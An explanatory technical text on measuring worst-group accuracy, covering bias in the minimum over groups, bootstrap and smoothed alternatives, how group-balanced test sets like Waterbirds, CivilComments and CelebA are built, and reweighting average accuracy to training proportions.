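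To test whether the problem depends on averaging the two labels within each group, Marchenko and Somov also took the minimum over the 16 combinations of identity and label in CivilComments, which is closer to how Waterbirds researchers define groups. The best gain was 6.5 points, compared with an average of 4.2 by chance, and was still within the range that chance could produce. This minimum mainly tracked how often the model answered "toxic". One prompt raised accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black people by 22 points, but the share of toxic ones the model caught fell from 82.4% to 60.8%, and balanced accuracy for that identity hardly changed.

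Four optimized prompts had significant gains on the group that was worst under the seed prompt, but none of these gains held when the researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B.

### How the number of groups lowers the score

The number of groups in a benchmark is its builder's choice, and it affects the results. Marchenko and Somov isolated this effect by dividing the MultiNLI examples into random groups while keeping the examples and the models' answers fixed. With a single group containing the whole test set, 17 of 22 optimized prompts had significant gains over the seed. With ten random groups, typically none did. The average size of the differences between prompts stayed the same, but the confidence intervals grew roughly with the square root of the number of groups.

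Random groups are a hard case because their true accuracies are nearly equal, so no group is reliably the worst. With the ten real genres, text from the language magazine *Verbatim* was the worst group for every prompt, and two of the gains remained. In both cases, adding groups to a benchmark without adding examples makes real improvements harder to detect.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested far more groups in *Stylized Meta-Album*. They combined photographs of subjects such as birds, plants and aircraft with visual styles such as clouds or Fauvist painting, and each pairing of a subject class with a style formed a group. Their experiments used 2 to 12 classes and an equal number of styles, giving 4 to 144 groups, with skewed training sets and balanced test sets. On the aircraft and texture images, worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero as the number of groups grew, even though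 average accuracy stayed fairly high.

Their explanation treats the group accuracies as independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For K classes and K styles, they give the expected minimum as

μ − σ √(2 log K²)

This expression is an approximation for large numbers of groups. With few groups, it correctly puts the expected minimum below the mean but overstates the gap. For four groups, it gives a gap of 1.67 standard deviations, while the exact value for a normal distribution is 1.03. With 144 groups of 200 test images and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the expected minimum would be about 72%.

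That is far from zero, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation for the aircraft and texture images. The σ in the formula also includes real differences between groups. Mussard and colleagues point out that a larger set of groups is more likely to contain one that is truly hard to classify, in which case the low score is correct. A worst-group accuracy from a benchmark with 144 groups is not comparable with one from a benchmark with four, but only part of the difference is statistical bias.

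### Bootstrapping the minimum

One remedy is to bootstrap the whole calculation. We resample the test examples within each group, recompute all the group accuracies, take the lowest, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results includes the uncertainty about which group is worst, which an interval for the lowest group alone leaves out.

The bootstrap makes the bias larger. Each resample starts from accuracies that already contain sampling error and adds new error of about the same size. In the example with four groups, the true minimum is 80%, the measured minimum averages 77.1%, and the minimum in the resamples averages 75.9%. We could use the 1.2-point drop from the measured minimum to the resampled one as an estimate of the bias and add it to the measured minimum. This would raise the average to 78.3%, which removes only about 40% of the bias.

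For very small groups, the bootstrap has the same weakness as the normal interval. If a group has 13 correct answers out of 13, both methods make its accuracy appear certain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that bootstrap intervals for disparities between small groups are often too narrow and off center, and recommends a Bayesian interval when any count is below ten.

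Medical researchers face the opposite bias when they run a trial, look for the subgroup of patients that benefited most, and report its benefit, which will usually be an overestimate. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) handles this with a de-biased bootstrap that Guo and He published in 2021. The method gives a lower confidence limit for the largest benefit, adjusted for the selection of the best subgroup. The equivalent for a classifier would be an upper confidence limit for its lowest group accuracy, which would help an auditor show that some group fares badly.

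### Correcting the disparity between groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, instead studied how much the groups differ overall. They showed that the usual measures of disparity, such as the gap between the best and worst groups, are too high on average, because sampling error spreads the measured accuracies apart even if the model performs equally well on every group.

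For one measure, the variance of the group accuracies, the error can be written exactly. The expected variance of the measured accuracies is the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance of a group. Subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the true variance between groups.

Suppose four groups of 200 images have measured accuracies of 83%, 81%, 79% and 77%. The variance of these four numbers is 6.7 squared percentage points, and the average sampling variance is 8.0. Subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number, so the estimated variance of the true accuracies is set to zero. The measured spread is no larger than chance would produce among equally accurate groups, so there is little reason to think that the group at 77% has the lowest true accuracy.

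Lum and colleagues then found that an ordinary bootstrap of this corrected variance fails because resampling adds a second layer of sampling error. Their *double-corrected* estimator subtracts both layers. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. When the groups had equal true performance, the 95% intervals from the singly corrected variance never contained the true value in 1,000 trials. When performance differed, they contained it 60% to 68% of the time. The double-corrected intervals contained it at least 93% of the time in every case.

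The correction also changed the result on real data. The researchers trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then compared how many of the high earners it identified in different racial and age groups. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

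This method is good for deciding whether a low minimum reflects a real difference between groups, but it doesn't estimate the minimum itself. A model that fails badly on one group out of a hundred could still have a small variance between groups. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test set is too small.

### Averaging the worst few groups

Mussard and colleagues propose *top-M worst-group accuracy*, the mean accuracy of the M lowest-scoring groups, which depends less on chance variation in a single group. This reduces the bias but does not remove it. In the example with ten equal groups, the mean of the lowest three has an expected value of about 77.0%, compared with 75.6% for the minimum, but that is still 3 points below the true accuracy.

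They suggest using the measure to choose training settings but still reporting ordinary worst-group accuracy at the end. To test this, they trained models on six datasets and chose the settings by average, worst-group or top-3 accuracy on the validation data. With 64 groups, selecting by top-3 accuracy led to the highest worst-group accuracy on the test data for five of the six datasets. On plant images, it reached 66.9%, compared with 59.5% when they selected by worst-group accuracy. Even selecting by average accuracy worked better than selecting by worst-group accuracy on four of the six.

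With 16 groups the results were mixed, and top-3 selection beat worst-group selection on only three datasets. Waterbirds and CelebA have just four groups each, so the top three are nearly the whole set and the method is of little use. On these datasets, Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was a much better basis for selection than average accuracy.

Marchenko and Somov tested smoothed measures for reporting results and concluded that smoothing the minimum does not solve the problem. They split each test set into halves 100 times, looked for differences between prompts that were distinguishable from zero on one half, and checked whether those differences had the same sign on the other half.

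| Measure | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 60% | 82% | 87% |
| Mean of the worst quarter of groups | 69% | 93% | same as the minimum |
| Soft minimum | 87–89% | 97% | 92–94% |
| Mean of all groups | 89% | 97% | 95% |

The soft minimum, a weighted combination in which low-scoring groups count for more, looks far more reliable than the minimum, but on CivilComments this was because it and the other smoothed measures mostly reflected overall accuracy rather than the worst group's. They ranked the prompts almost exactly as the plain mean did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, while their correlations with the minimum were only 0.60 to 0.69. On MultiNLI, the mean of the worst quarter did agree closely with the minimum, but there the prompts tended to move accuracy in all genres in the same direction.

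This doesn't contradict the results of Mussard and colleagues. A steady metric can be better for choosing settings even if it measures something slightly different, but readers of the final score want to know about the worst group.

### Checking which group is worst, or fixing it in advance

A bootstrap also shows how often the same group stays worst, and Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting this. Doing so adds one line to a paper and requires no new predictions. From a figure of 47%, as on CivilComments, readers can infer that the minimum is probably too low and that two methods' scores may come from different groups, but they can't use it to correct the score.

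When groups differ in size, which group is worst also depends on how "worst" is defined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares three definitions: the group with the lowest measured accuracy, the one with the lowest upper confidence limit, and the one with the lowest lower limit. On some datasets these are three different groups. Suppose a model gets 75% of 20 examples right in one group and 78% of 500 in another. The first group has the lower accuracy, but its upper limit by the paper's formula is 90.9%, compared with 81.0% for the second. The evidence that the model's accuracy is below, say, 85% is therefore much stronger for the second group. Equal group sizes largely remove this ambiguity because they give all the confidence intervals similar widths.

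Only naming the group before looking at the test results removes the bias completely. The accuracy on waterbirds on land is an unbiased estimate, however many other groups there are, as long as nobody chose that group because of its score. In the prompt study, the gain on the initially worst group can never be smaller than the gain in the minimum, and the difference shows how much of that group's improvement is missing from the gain in the minimum. Picking that group from the same test data makes the seed prompt look slightly worse than it is and so inflates the gain. For Amharic, this inflation was less than a twentieth of the gain, and the researchers had in any case predicted that Amharic would be the worst language before they collected the data.

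A method can help one group and ruin another, so tracking only a fixed group can miss the damage. Octadion and colleagues saw this on CelebA with a method that gives extra weight to examples the original model gets wrong. On three of their four networks, it overcorrected so far that it labeled about 86% of people blond, when only about 15% were. Worst-group accuracy fell to between 1% and 3%, and the worst group was now one of the large ones. Accuracy on blond men alone would not have revealed this failure. It is therefore better to report both the fixed group's accuracy and the minimum.

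If no group is an obvious choice, researchers can pick the group with the lowest accuracy on the validation set and measure its accuracy on the test set. The result is an unbiased estimate for that group, but it can overestimate the true minimum because another group may actually be worse. This could easily happen with the skewed validation set described earlier, which has only 13 waterbirds on land.

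## How is a group-balanced test set built?

Researchers call two kinds of test set "balanced". In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each class appear on land and half on water, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds 3.5 to 1. Other test sets have the same number of examples in every group.

Both kinds of test set remove the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute. The difference between them matters for a classifier that predicts "landbird" for every image.

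| Share of images classified correctly | Training proportions | Waterbirds test set | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses only the background | 95.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier that always answers "landbird" | 76.8% | 77.8% | 50% |

A classifier that has learned nothing about birds can get a raw test average of 78% on Waterbirds by always predicting the larger class. If the groups were equal in size, neither class would be larger, so favoring one would not raise the average.

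To make the groups in Waterbirds equal in size, we would have to discard 3,226 of the 4,510 landbird images, and the measured accuracy on waterbirds on land would be no more precise than before. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires enough examples in every group, but not the same number in each. When examples are scarce, balancing within each class is usually better than making all groups equal.

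### Composing images from parts

The easiest way to get rare examples is to make them. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of bird photographs that comes with the species and exact outline of each bird. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.
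2. They kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs, and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation.
3. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of scenery. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.
4. They used the skewed 95-to-5 mix of backgrounds only for the training set, and divided the backgrounds evenly within each class for both the validation and test sets.

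Balancing the test set took almost no extra work, because pasting a gull into a forest is no harder than pasting it onto the sea. Sagawa and colleagues point out that they could balance it only because they controlled how the images were made.

This method can produce any combination of bird and background, but it can't produce more birds. CUB's test photographs include 1,284 waterbirds, and each one appears on a single background, which leaves 642 per group. The designers could have pasted every bird onto both backgrounds. That would have doubled the size of each group and narrowed the 95% interval at 90% accuracy from ±2.3 points to ±1.6. It would also have shown directly how many birds a classifier recognizes on water but not on land. (The errors in the two group accuracies would then be correlated, so an interval for the gap between them would have to use the paired formula.)

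Composition also needs an outline of every object, which CUB has but most datasets don't. A gull pasted into a bamboo forest doesn't look quite like a real photograph, which limits how far the results apply to real images.

The method is even more useful when there are several spurious attributes. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, in which each image combines a car with a background and a second object. The classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. The background is urban or rural, and the second object is typical of a city, such as a fire hydrant, or of the countryside, such as a cow. Two kinds of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

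In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images. Neither matches in 5% of 5% of the images, or one in 400. A test set of 5,000 images with these proportions would have about six images in each of the two rarest groups, compared with 625 if all eight groups were the same size.

### Moving examples from the training set to the test set

Sagawa and colleagues couldn't write new sentence pairs for MultiNLI, so they divided the existing ones differently. The standard split uses about 90% of the examples for training and 5% as a public development set. The last 5% is a hidden test set that researchers can use only through an online leaderboard, which doesn't report accuracy by group.

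The training and development sets were merged, shuffled and split into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Groups were assigned by checking whether the second sentence contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Using a word list costs far less than hiring people to label negation, but it misses negation expressed in other ways.

The smallest group has 1,521 examples in the new training set, so it should have about 910 in the test set. It had only about 150 in the public development set. If a model's accuracy on that group were 66%, the new split would narrow the 95% confidence interval from about ±7.6 points to ±3.1.

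The test set is larger but not balanced, because shuffling moves examples from every group in the same proportion. The designers had to add roughly 104,000 examples to the test set to gain about 760 in the rarest group. The training set shrank from about 390,000 examples to 206,175. Because the test set has nearly the same group shares as the training set, its raw average accuracy already reflects the training proportions.

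A shuffle can also put related examples in both the training and test sets. MultiNLI's annotators usually wrote three second sentences to pair with each first sentence. Unless the shuffle keeps those three pairs together, the same first sentence may appear in both sets.

### Enlarging, merging and dropping groups

CivilComments, a collection of online comments on news articles, has many small groups. Annotators marked whether each comment was toxic and which identities it mentioned. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included CivilComments in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data. They changed the original version in three ways to measure worst-group accuracy more precisely.

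The original data had separate articles for training and testing. The designers first tripled the test set by keeping the test articles and adding twice as many randomly chosen training articles. They moved whole articles, so no discussion thread is split between training and testing. The final test set has 133,782 comments, or 30% of the data.

Second, they merged identities into broader categories. The LGBTQ category covers comments that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people, or another sexual orientation or gender. The category for other religions covers comments that mention Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, atheists or several smaller groups.

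Third, they left out mentions of psychiatric or mental illness, because there were too few to estimate accuracy well.

Eight identities remained, each with at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 comments. If the test set had stayed at its original size, this group would have had about 170, and the 95% interval around an accuracy of 72% would have been ±6.7 points instead of ±3.9.

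Merging groups makes an estimate more precise partly by changing what it measures. Accuracy on a merged group can hide a failure on one of its parts, just as an overall average can hide a failure on one group. In CivilComments-WILDS, the choice was between an imprecise estimate for each small religion and a precise one for all of them together, which can't show whether the classifier fails on comments about Hindus.

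Dropping a group carries a similar risk. Koh and colleagues note that their baseline models seemed to do better on comments about mental illness than on the other groups, so that group probably wouldn't have been the worst. This is a reasonable reason to drop the group when evaluating those models, but the estimate came from the same scarce data that led them to drop it, and a later training method could do worse on that group.

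The finished test set is still far from balanced. Its largest group, non-toxic comments that mention women, has 14,179 comments, 27 times as many as the smallest. Many comments mention more than one identity, so the groups overlap, which complicates any weighted average.

### Subsampling to equal groups

Anyone who has labeled groups can make them equal by keeping as many examples of each as the smallest group contains. With k groups, the resulting test set has

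number of examples kept = k × size of the smallest group

Equalizing group sizes by discarding examples can waste most of a test set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses a CelebA test set of 20,260 photographs, of which 165 show blond men. Four groups of that size would contain 660 photographs, so equalizing the groups would discard 97% of the data. The official CelebA test split would shrink from 19,962 photographs to 720.

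This would not improve the estimate for blond men, and it would make the other three estimates much less precise. It would also increase the downward bias of the minimum.

The reproducibility study left this test set skewed but used equal groups for three others, with 400, 1,700 and 4,850 images per group. The largest of these also comes from CelebA. Its task is to recognize whether a person is smiling, and the spurious attribute is how opaque a watermark is. The researchers added the watermarks themselves, so, unlike with gender, they could make as many examples of each combination as they had photographs of smiling and unsmiling people.

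Subsampling makes more sense when data are plentiful and each prediction costs money. Marchenko and Somov kept their test sets to 3,000–5,000 examples, and their language model queries cost $89.82 in total. Using the full CivilComments-WILDS test set would have taken 37 times as many queries for that benchmark.

Each comment was assigned to only one group so that the groups would not overlap. A comment that mentioned several identities went to whichever came first on a fixed list, so a comment about Christian women counted toward either women or Christians depending on the order of the list.

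Their data also show that a balanced test set can become unbalanced after it is drawn. On the multilingual toxicity benchmark, one prompt produced no readable label for 79 English comments, 16% of the English test set. The researchers dropped these comments for every prompt so that they could compare all prompts on the same examples, which left English with fewer examples than planned. They then checked that counting the missing answers as errors wouldn't change their conclusions. Designers should decide how to score missing answers before testing, since a model that fails to answer hard questions could otherwise look better than it is.

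### Choosing which attributes to balance

Every additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a label and two attributes, which made eight groups, and tested models on data with equal shares of each group. For CelebA, the label was blond hair and the attributes were gender and smiling. The official test split has 180 photographs of blond men, so dividing them by smiling would leave at most 90 in the smaller group.

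Adding attributes makes a test set harder to build, but leaving out a relevant one can be worse. Alloula and colleagues based their experiments on a real case in which a chest X-ray model worked better for one sex than the other. Researchers first suspected differences between men's and women's bodies, but rebalancing the training data by sex didn't help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared at different rates in images of men and women. Once researchers balanced the test data by the presence of these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

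A test set with equal numbers of men and women would have revealed the gap but not its cause. The designer has to suspect that an attribute matters before balancing the test set on it, and someone has to label that attribute in every example.

### Resampling to a chosen correlation

Octadion and colleagues wanted to test models at several strengths of correlation, so they drew test sets with different proportions from the same images. If ρ is the chance that the attribute matches the label and the two classes are equally common, the group shares are

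- ρ/2 for each of the two matching groups
- (1 − ρ)/2 for each of the two mismatched groups

At ρ = 0.95, two of the groups each have a 47.5% share and the other two each have 2.5%. At ρ = 0.5, all four groups are the same size. The researchers first randomly split their evaluation images into equal calibration and test sets. They then drew images from each group with replacement, so the same image could be drawn more than once.

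Drawing with replacement makes any group mix possible, but the number of draws can greatly overstate the amount of independent data. In one set of CelebA experiments, the "matching" groups included blond men. At ρ = 0.95, the test set contained 7,095 draws from that group but only 140 different photographs, so each appeared about 51 times on average. Treating the draws as independent would give a 95% interval of ±0.7 points at 90% accuracy, whereas the correct interval for 140 photographs is about ±5 points. Anyone who resamples this way should report both counts, as the researchers did.

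Resampling is unnecessary for accuracy alone. Weighting each group's measured accuracy by its share of the desired mix gives the average directly, uses every image once and adds no noise from resampling. Resampling is useful for quantities that can't be calculated from the group accuracies. Octadion and colleagues needed it because one of their methods sets a single threshold for all groups, and that threshold depends on the group proportions in the calibration data.

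### Why CelebA's official test split stays skewed

Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA's official split unchanged, and most later researchers have done the same. Balancing the groups would mean either creating more images of blond men, which is harder than pasting a gull onto a forest background as in Waterbirds, or discarding nearly all the photographs.

A new split in the style of MultiNLI would raise the number of blond men in the test set from 180 to roughly 520. But it would cut the number in the training set from 1,387 to about 870, and models already do badly on this group. Photographs of the same celebrity could end up in both the training and test sets unless the designers split the data by person. Results on the new split also wouldn't be comparable with several years of published results on the old one.

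Keeping the skewed split means the raw test average needs little or no correction, because blond men make up 0.90% of the test photographs and 0.85% of the training photographs. The only drawback is that worst-group accuracy depends on just 180 photographs.

Some researchers work around this. Octadion and colleagues pooled the official validation and test images, set some aside for retraining, and evaluated on the remaining 29,872. They warn that their accuracies are not directly comparable with published ones, partly for this reason. Others replace gender with an attribute they control, such as a watermark. This precisely measures reliance on the watermark but not on gender, and a classifier that ignores watermarks may still rely on gender.

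### Collecting or generating new examples

When no existing data is suitable, designers can collect more. About one in 117 CelebA training photographs shows a blond man. At that rate, designers would have to look through about 101,000 randomly sampled photographs to find 865 of blond men, enough for an interval of ±2 points at 90% accuracy.

A targeted search would be much faster, but it could change the kinds of images in the group. An image search for "blond man" might mostly return well-lit portraits of men with very light hair. A classifier would probably do better on those than on the blond men in CelebA, so the test set would overstate the classifier's accuracy on the group. The larger sample would reduce sampling error but introduce this bias, which confidence intervals don't account for.

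A generative model can also supply examples. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) tests this on tables of data about people, such as census and medical records. Its method, 3S Testing, trains a generative model on the real test set, uses it to generate new records from a small group, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. The paper checks these estimates against the accuracy on a much larger set of real data.

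For groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex, the estimates from generated data were off by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for estimates from the real test set alone.

Generated data can help even though the generator is trained only on the same test set. The generator can use patterns that the small group shares with larger ones, much as regression methods for pooling groups do. If income depends on education in the same way for everyone, the generator can learn this from the whole dataset and use it to produce more records for a group that has only a few.

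The improvement is large, but the result is still imprecise. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, an average error of 12 points is about what we would get from seven or eight real examples. Generated data may therefore be worth using when a group has three examples, but they are a poor substitute for a few hundred real ones. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method can fail with only a handful of real examples. They recommend training several generators and using the spread of the resulting estimates to measure uncertainty. Intervals built this way contained the true accuracy more often than standard bootstrap intervals did.

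Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, studied the same idea mathematically. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and compare the classifier's loss on real and generated examples within each one. With unlimited data, their lower bound is

true error ≥ error on generated data − average difference in loss between real and generated examples

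If a classifier gets 20% of the generated examples wrong and the average difference in loss is 0.15, its true error rate is at least 5%. A better generator makes the difference smaller and this lower bound more informative. The method generates many examples and selects those that give the highest lower bound. It estimated error more accurately than earlier methods on simulated and tabular data.

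But measuring that difference takes real examples, and a rare group has few of them. Hoang Thanh and colleagues estimate a classifier's overall error, so their results also don't guarantee a good estimate of its error on the worst group.

Both studies used much simpler data than photographs. CelebA contains few blond men, so a generator trained on it may draw them with features learned from blond women. A classifier's errors on these images could then come from the generator's faults as much as from its own. Waterbirds avoids part of this problem because its birds and backgrounds are real and only their combination is new.

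For text, Koh and colleagues suggest filling in sentence templates to test models on comments that mention several identities, of which CivilComments has too few. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of sentences with known labels, but sentences from the same template are so alike that a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand real comments.

### Building a test set step by step

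Someone building a new test set could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the groups.** List the labels and the attributes that a classifier might wrongly rely on, and label both for every candidate test example. Make each example belong to exactly one group if possible. Choose the attributes before seeing any test results.

2. **Fix the smallest acceptable group size.** Calculate it from the precision that the worst-group accuracy needs (about 140 examples for ±5 points at 90% accuracy). If a group falls short, collect or compose more examples, or report its accuracy with a wide interval. Merge it with another group only if the combined accuracy would still be useful.

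3. **Sample at random within each group.** It is fine to take every available waterbird on land and only a tenth of the landbirds on land, as long as chance decides which tenth. Choosing the clearest pictures would make the classifier look better than it is, and choosing pictures that an earlier model got wrong would make it look worse.

4. **Keep the sources of the training and test data apart.** Split by article, patient or person before drawing any examples, so that related ones stay together. For composed images, the objects and the backgrounds should both come from separate pools. Remove duplicates, and if any example has to appear more than once, publish the number of different examples in each group.

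5. **Record the training group shares.** Publish the number of training and test examples in every group. Count the training examples after the final split, because moving rare examples to the test set changes the shares. For example, taking 300 blond men out of CelebA's training set would reduce their share from 0.85% to 0.67%. If the original shares describe the data that the classifier will meet in use, publish those as well.

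## How is average accuracy reweighted to match the training distribution?

The rule that Sagawa and colleagues use for Waterbirds has two steps. They measure the test accuracy of each group separately, then take a weighted average in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the training set:

reweighted average = Σ_g π_g â_g

Here π_g is the training share of group g and â_g is its measured test accuracy. The test set's proportions don't appear in the formula, so a designer can add as many examples from rare groups as needed without changing what the average estimates, as long as the examples within each group are of the same kind in the training and test sets. *ViG-Bias* (2024), a paper on finding and reducing biases in image classifiers, uses the same rule and calls the result "adjusted average accuracy".

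### Weighting each test example

We can get the same number by weighting individual test examples. Suppose the test set has n examples, of which n_g belong to group g. The group's test share is n_g/n, and its *importance weight* is its training share divided by its test share:

w_g = π_g / (n_g / n)

Each correct answer from group g then counts as w_g correct answers instead of one. We add up the weighted correct answers and divide by n:

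reweighted average = (1/n) Σ_i w_g(i) c_i

where c_i is 1 if the classifier gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't, and g(i) is the group that example i belongs to.

To prove that the two forms are equal, sort the sum by group. Group g has n_g â_g correct answers, each worth w_g, so its contribution is

(1/n) × n_g â_g × (π_g n / n_g) = π_g â_g

Both n and n_g cancel. Adding the contributions of all the groups gives Σ_g π_g â_g, which is the first form.

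A perfect classifier scores Σ_g π_g = 100%, so the weights average 1 over the test set. All examples in a group have the same weight, so weighting doesn't change any group's accuracy or the worst-group accuracy.

In Python, with the NumPy library, the whole calculation takes a few lines:

```
groups = np.unique(train_group)
share = [(train_group == g).mean() for g in groups]
acc = [correct[test_group == g].mean() for g in groups]
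reweighted_average = np.dot(share, acc)
worst_group_accuracy = min(acc)
```

The reweighted average can't be computed if a group from the training set has no test examples, because that group's accuracy is unknown. Code should report an error in that case. Skipping the group would leave the remaining training shares adding up to less than one, and rescaling them would assume that the missing group's accuracy equals the weighted average of the others.

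Benchmark designers can save users this work by publishing evaluation code. The WILDS package has an evaluation function for each of its datasets. The function takes the predictions, the true labels and information such as group membership, and returns the metrics the benchmark reports, so everyone who uses it calculates the average in the same way.

### The weights for Waterbirds

Each Waterbirds weight is the group's image count, as listed by Chakraborty and colleagues, divided by the total count. The accuracies in the table are invented to show how the weights affect the average.

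| Group | Training share | Test share | Weight | Invented accuracy | Share × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 38.9% | 1.87 | 99% | 72.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 38.9% | 0.099 | 80% | 3.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 11.1% | 0.105 | 60% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 11.1% | 1.99 | 95% | 20.9% |

Reweighting makes a correct answer on a waterbird on water count almost twice as much as it would in an unweighted average, and a correct answer on a waterbird on land count about a tenth as much. The 642 test images of waterbirds on land together count as much as 68 images, the number a test set of this size would contain at the training proportions.

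The last column adds up to a reweighted average of 96.9%. The same four accuracies give three other figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reweighted average | 96.9% |
| Raw test average | 86.8% |
| Equal-weight group average | 83.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% |

The raw test average is 10 points lower than the reweighted one because half of the test images show a bird against the wrong background, compared with 5% of the training images. Reweighting would hardly change the average on CelebA's official test split, where the weight for blond men is 0.95.

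The per-example form is also useful for measures other than accuracy. Hsu (2023), in *Balanced error rate*, defines a subgroup's weight as its share of the target distribution divided by its share of the source distribution, and notes that the weight can scale any quantity that is averaged over examples. Precision, the fraction of "waterbird" answers that are right, is a ratio of two counts, and both have to be weighted. In the invented example, the raw counts give a precision of 68%, because the test set contains so many landbirds on water that the classifier mistakes for waterbirds. With the weights, precision is 94%. The raw figure therefore greatly understates how reliable the answer "waterbird" would be under training conditions.

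### The sampling error of the reweighted average

The measured accuracies of the groups come from separate images, so their errors are independent. Multiplying an accuracy by π_g multiplies its variance by π_g², and the variances of independent terms add up. The variance of the reweighted average is therefore

variance = Σ_g π_g² a_g(1 − a_g) / n_g

In the invented example, this gives a standard error of 0.25 points. Almost all of the variance comes from the two common groups, with 59% from waterbirds on water and 38% from landbirds on land. Accuracy on waterbirds on land has a much larger standard error of 1.9 points, but it adds very little to the variance because that group has a weight of only 1.2% in the average.

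By comparison, if a random test set of the same size (5,794 images) had the training proportions, its ordinary average accuracy would have a standard error of 0.23 points.

| Standard error | Random test set with training shares | Waterbirds test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.23 points | 0.25 points |
| Accuracy on waterbirds on land | 6.0 points | 1.9 points |

Over-representing the rare groups in the test set makes the average accuracy estimate about 0.02 points less precise, but it reduces the error in the estimate for waterbirds on land by two thirds, which makes it well worth doing when worst-group accuracy matters.

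The loss of precision is larger for a classifier that does equally well on every group. If all four accuracies were 90%, the standard error of the average would be 0.53 points on the Waterbirds test set and 0.39 on the random one, because the common groups would then have as much variance per image as the rare ones, and the Waterbirds test set has fewer images from the common groups than a random sample would.

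Published standard errors may not account for the weights. Sagawa and colleagues report an average of 93.5% for group DRO on Waterbirds, with a standard error of 0.3 points. That matches the simple formula √(a(1 − a)/n) for 5,794 images, which ignores the weights. The model's worst-group accuracy is 91.4%, so all four group accuracies are at least that high. Any combination of such accuracies that averages 93.5% gives a weighted standard error of 0.42 to 0.44 points. The difference is too small to change any of their conclusions, but the formula with the weights is the correct one.

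### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have a quick way to express how much precision weighting costs. Leslie Kish's *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal. It shrinks as the weights vary more, because a few heavily weighted observations dominate the average. For the Waterbirds weights it is about 3,200, which suggests that weighting loses the equivalent of 45% of the 5,794 test images.

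In the invented example, the real loss is much smaller, at 16%, because a random test set with the training proportions would need about 4,880 images to match the standard error of 0.25 points.

Kish's formula overstates the loss because it assumes that every observation has the same variance. The proof in *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for correcting biased survey samples, uses this assumption to simplify the variance of a weighted average. That variance is a sum of squared weights, each multiplied by the variance of its own observation. We can take the observations' variances out of the sum, and get a formula that depends on the weights alone, only if they are all equal.

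In the example, the variance of a single score, a(1 − a), differs widely between groups. It is 0.010 for landbirds on land and 0.048 for waterbirds on water, but 0.16 and 0.24 for the two rare groups. Scores vary least for the images with large weights. This is typical of classifiers that rely on a spurious attribute, since they do well on the groups that are common in training.

Kish's formula is exact for a classifier with the same accuracy on every group, and the effective sample size is then about 3,200. The formula is therefore a useful warning before anyone has measured the group accuracies. Once they are known, the variance formula is just as easy to calculate and gives the correct answer.

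### Two older methods from statistics

*Stratified sampling* divides a population into groups, called strata, samples each one separately and weights the results by population share. A national survey might interview extra people in a small region to learn about that region, then give each of them less weight in the national average. The Waterbirds test set likewise includes extra images of rare combinations of bird and background, and each of these images counts for less in the average accuracy.

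*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) applies this theory to evaluating machine learning models. Its variance formula has one more factor than the one above. This factor reduces the variance when the sample covers much of a finite pool, and makes it zero when every example in the pool has a label. A company that wants to know a model's accuracy on last month's 10,000 customer messages should include the factor, but benchmark users should leave it out because they want to know how a model does on new images.

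Stratification can make an average more precise even if the sample has the same proportions as the population. In a purely random sample, the number of waterbirds on land varies by chance, and a sample with unusually many of them makes the classifier look worse. Fixing the number in each group removes that variation. In the invented example, the standard error falls from 0.23 points to 0.21. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows that the gain is larger when accuracy differs more between strata, and zero when all strata have the same accuracy.

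The second method, *importance sampling*, draws examples from one distribution to estimate an average over another. It multiplies each result by the example's probability under the second distribution divided by its probability under the first. For a group-balanced test set, that ratio is the same for every example in a group and equals w_g.

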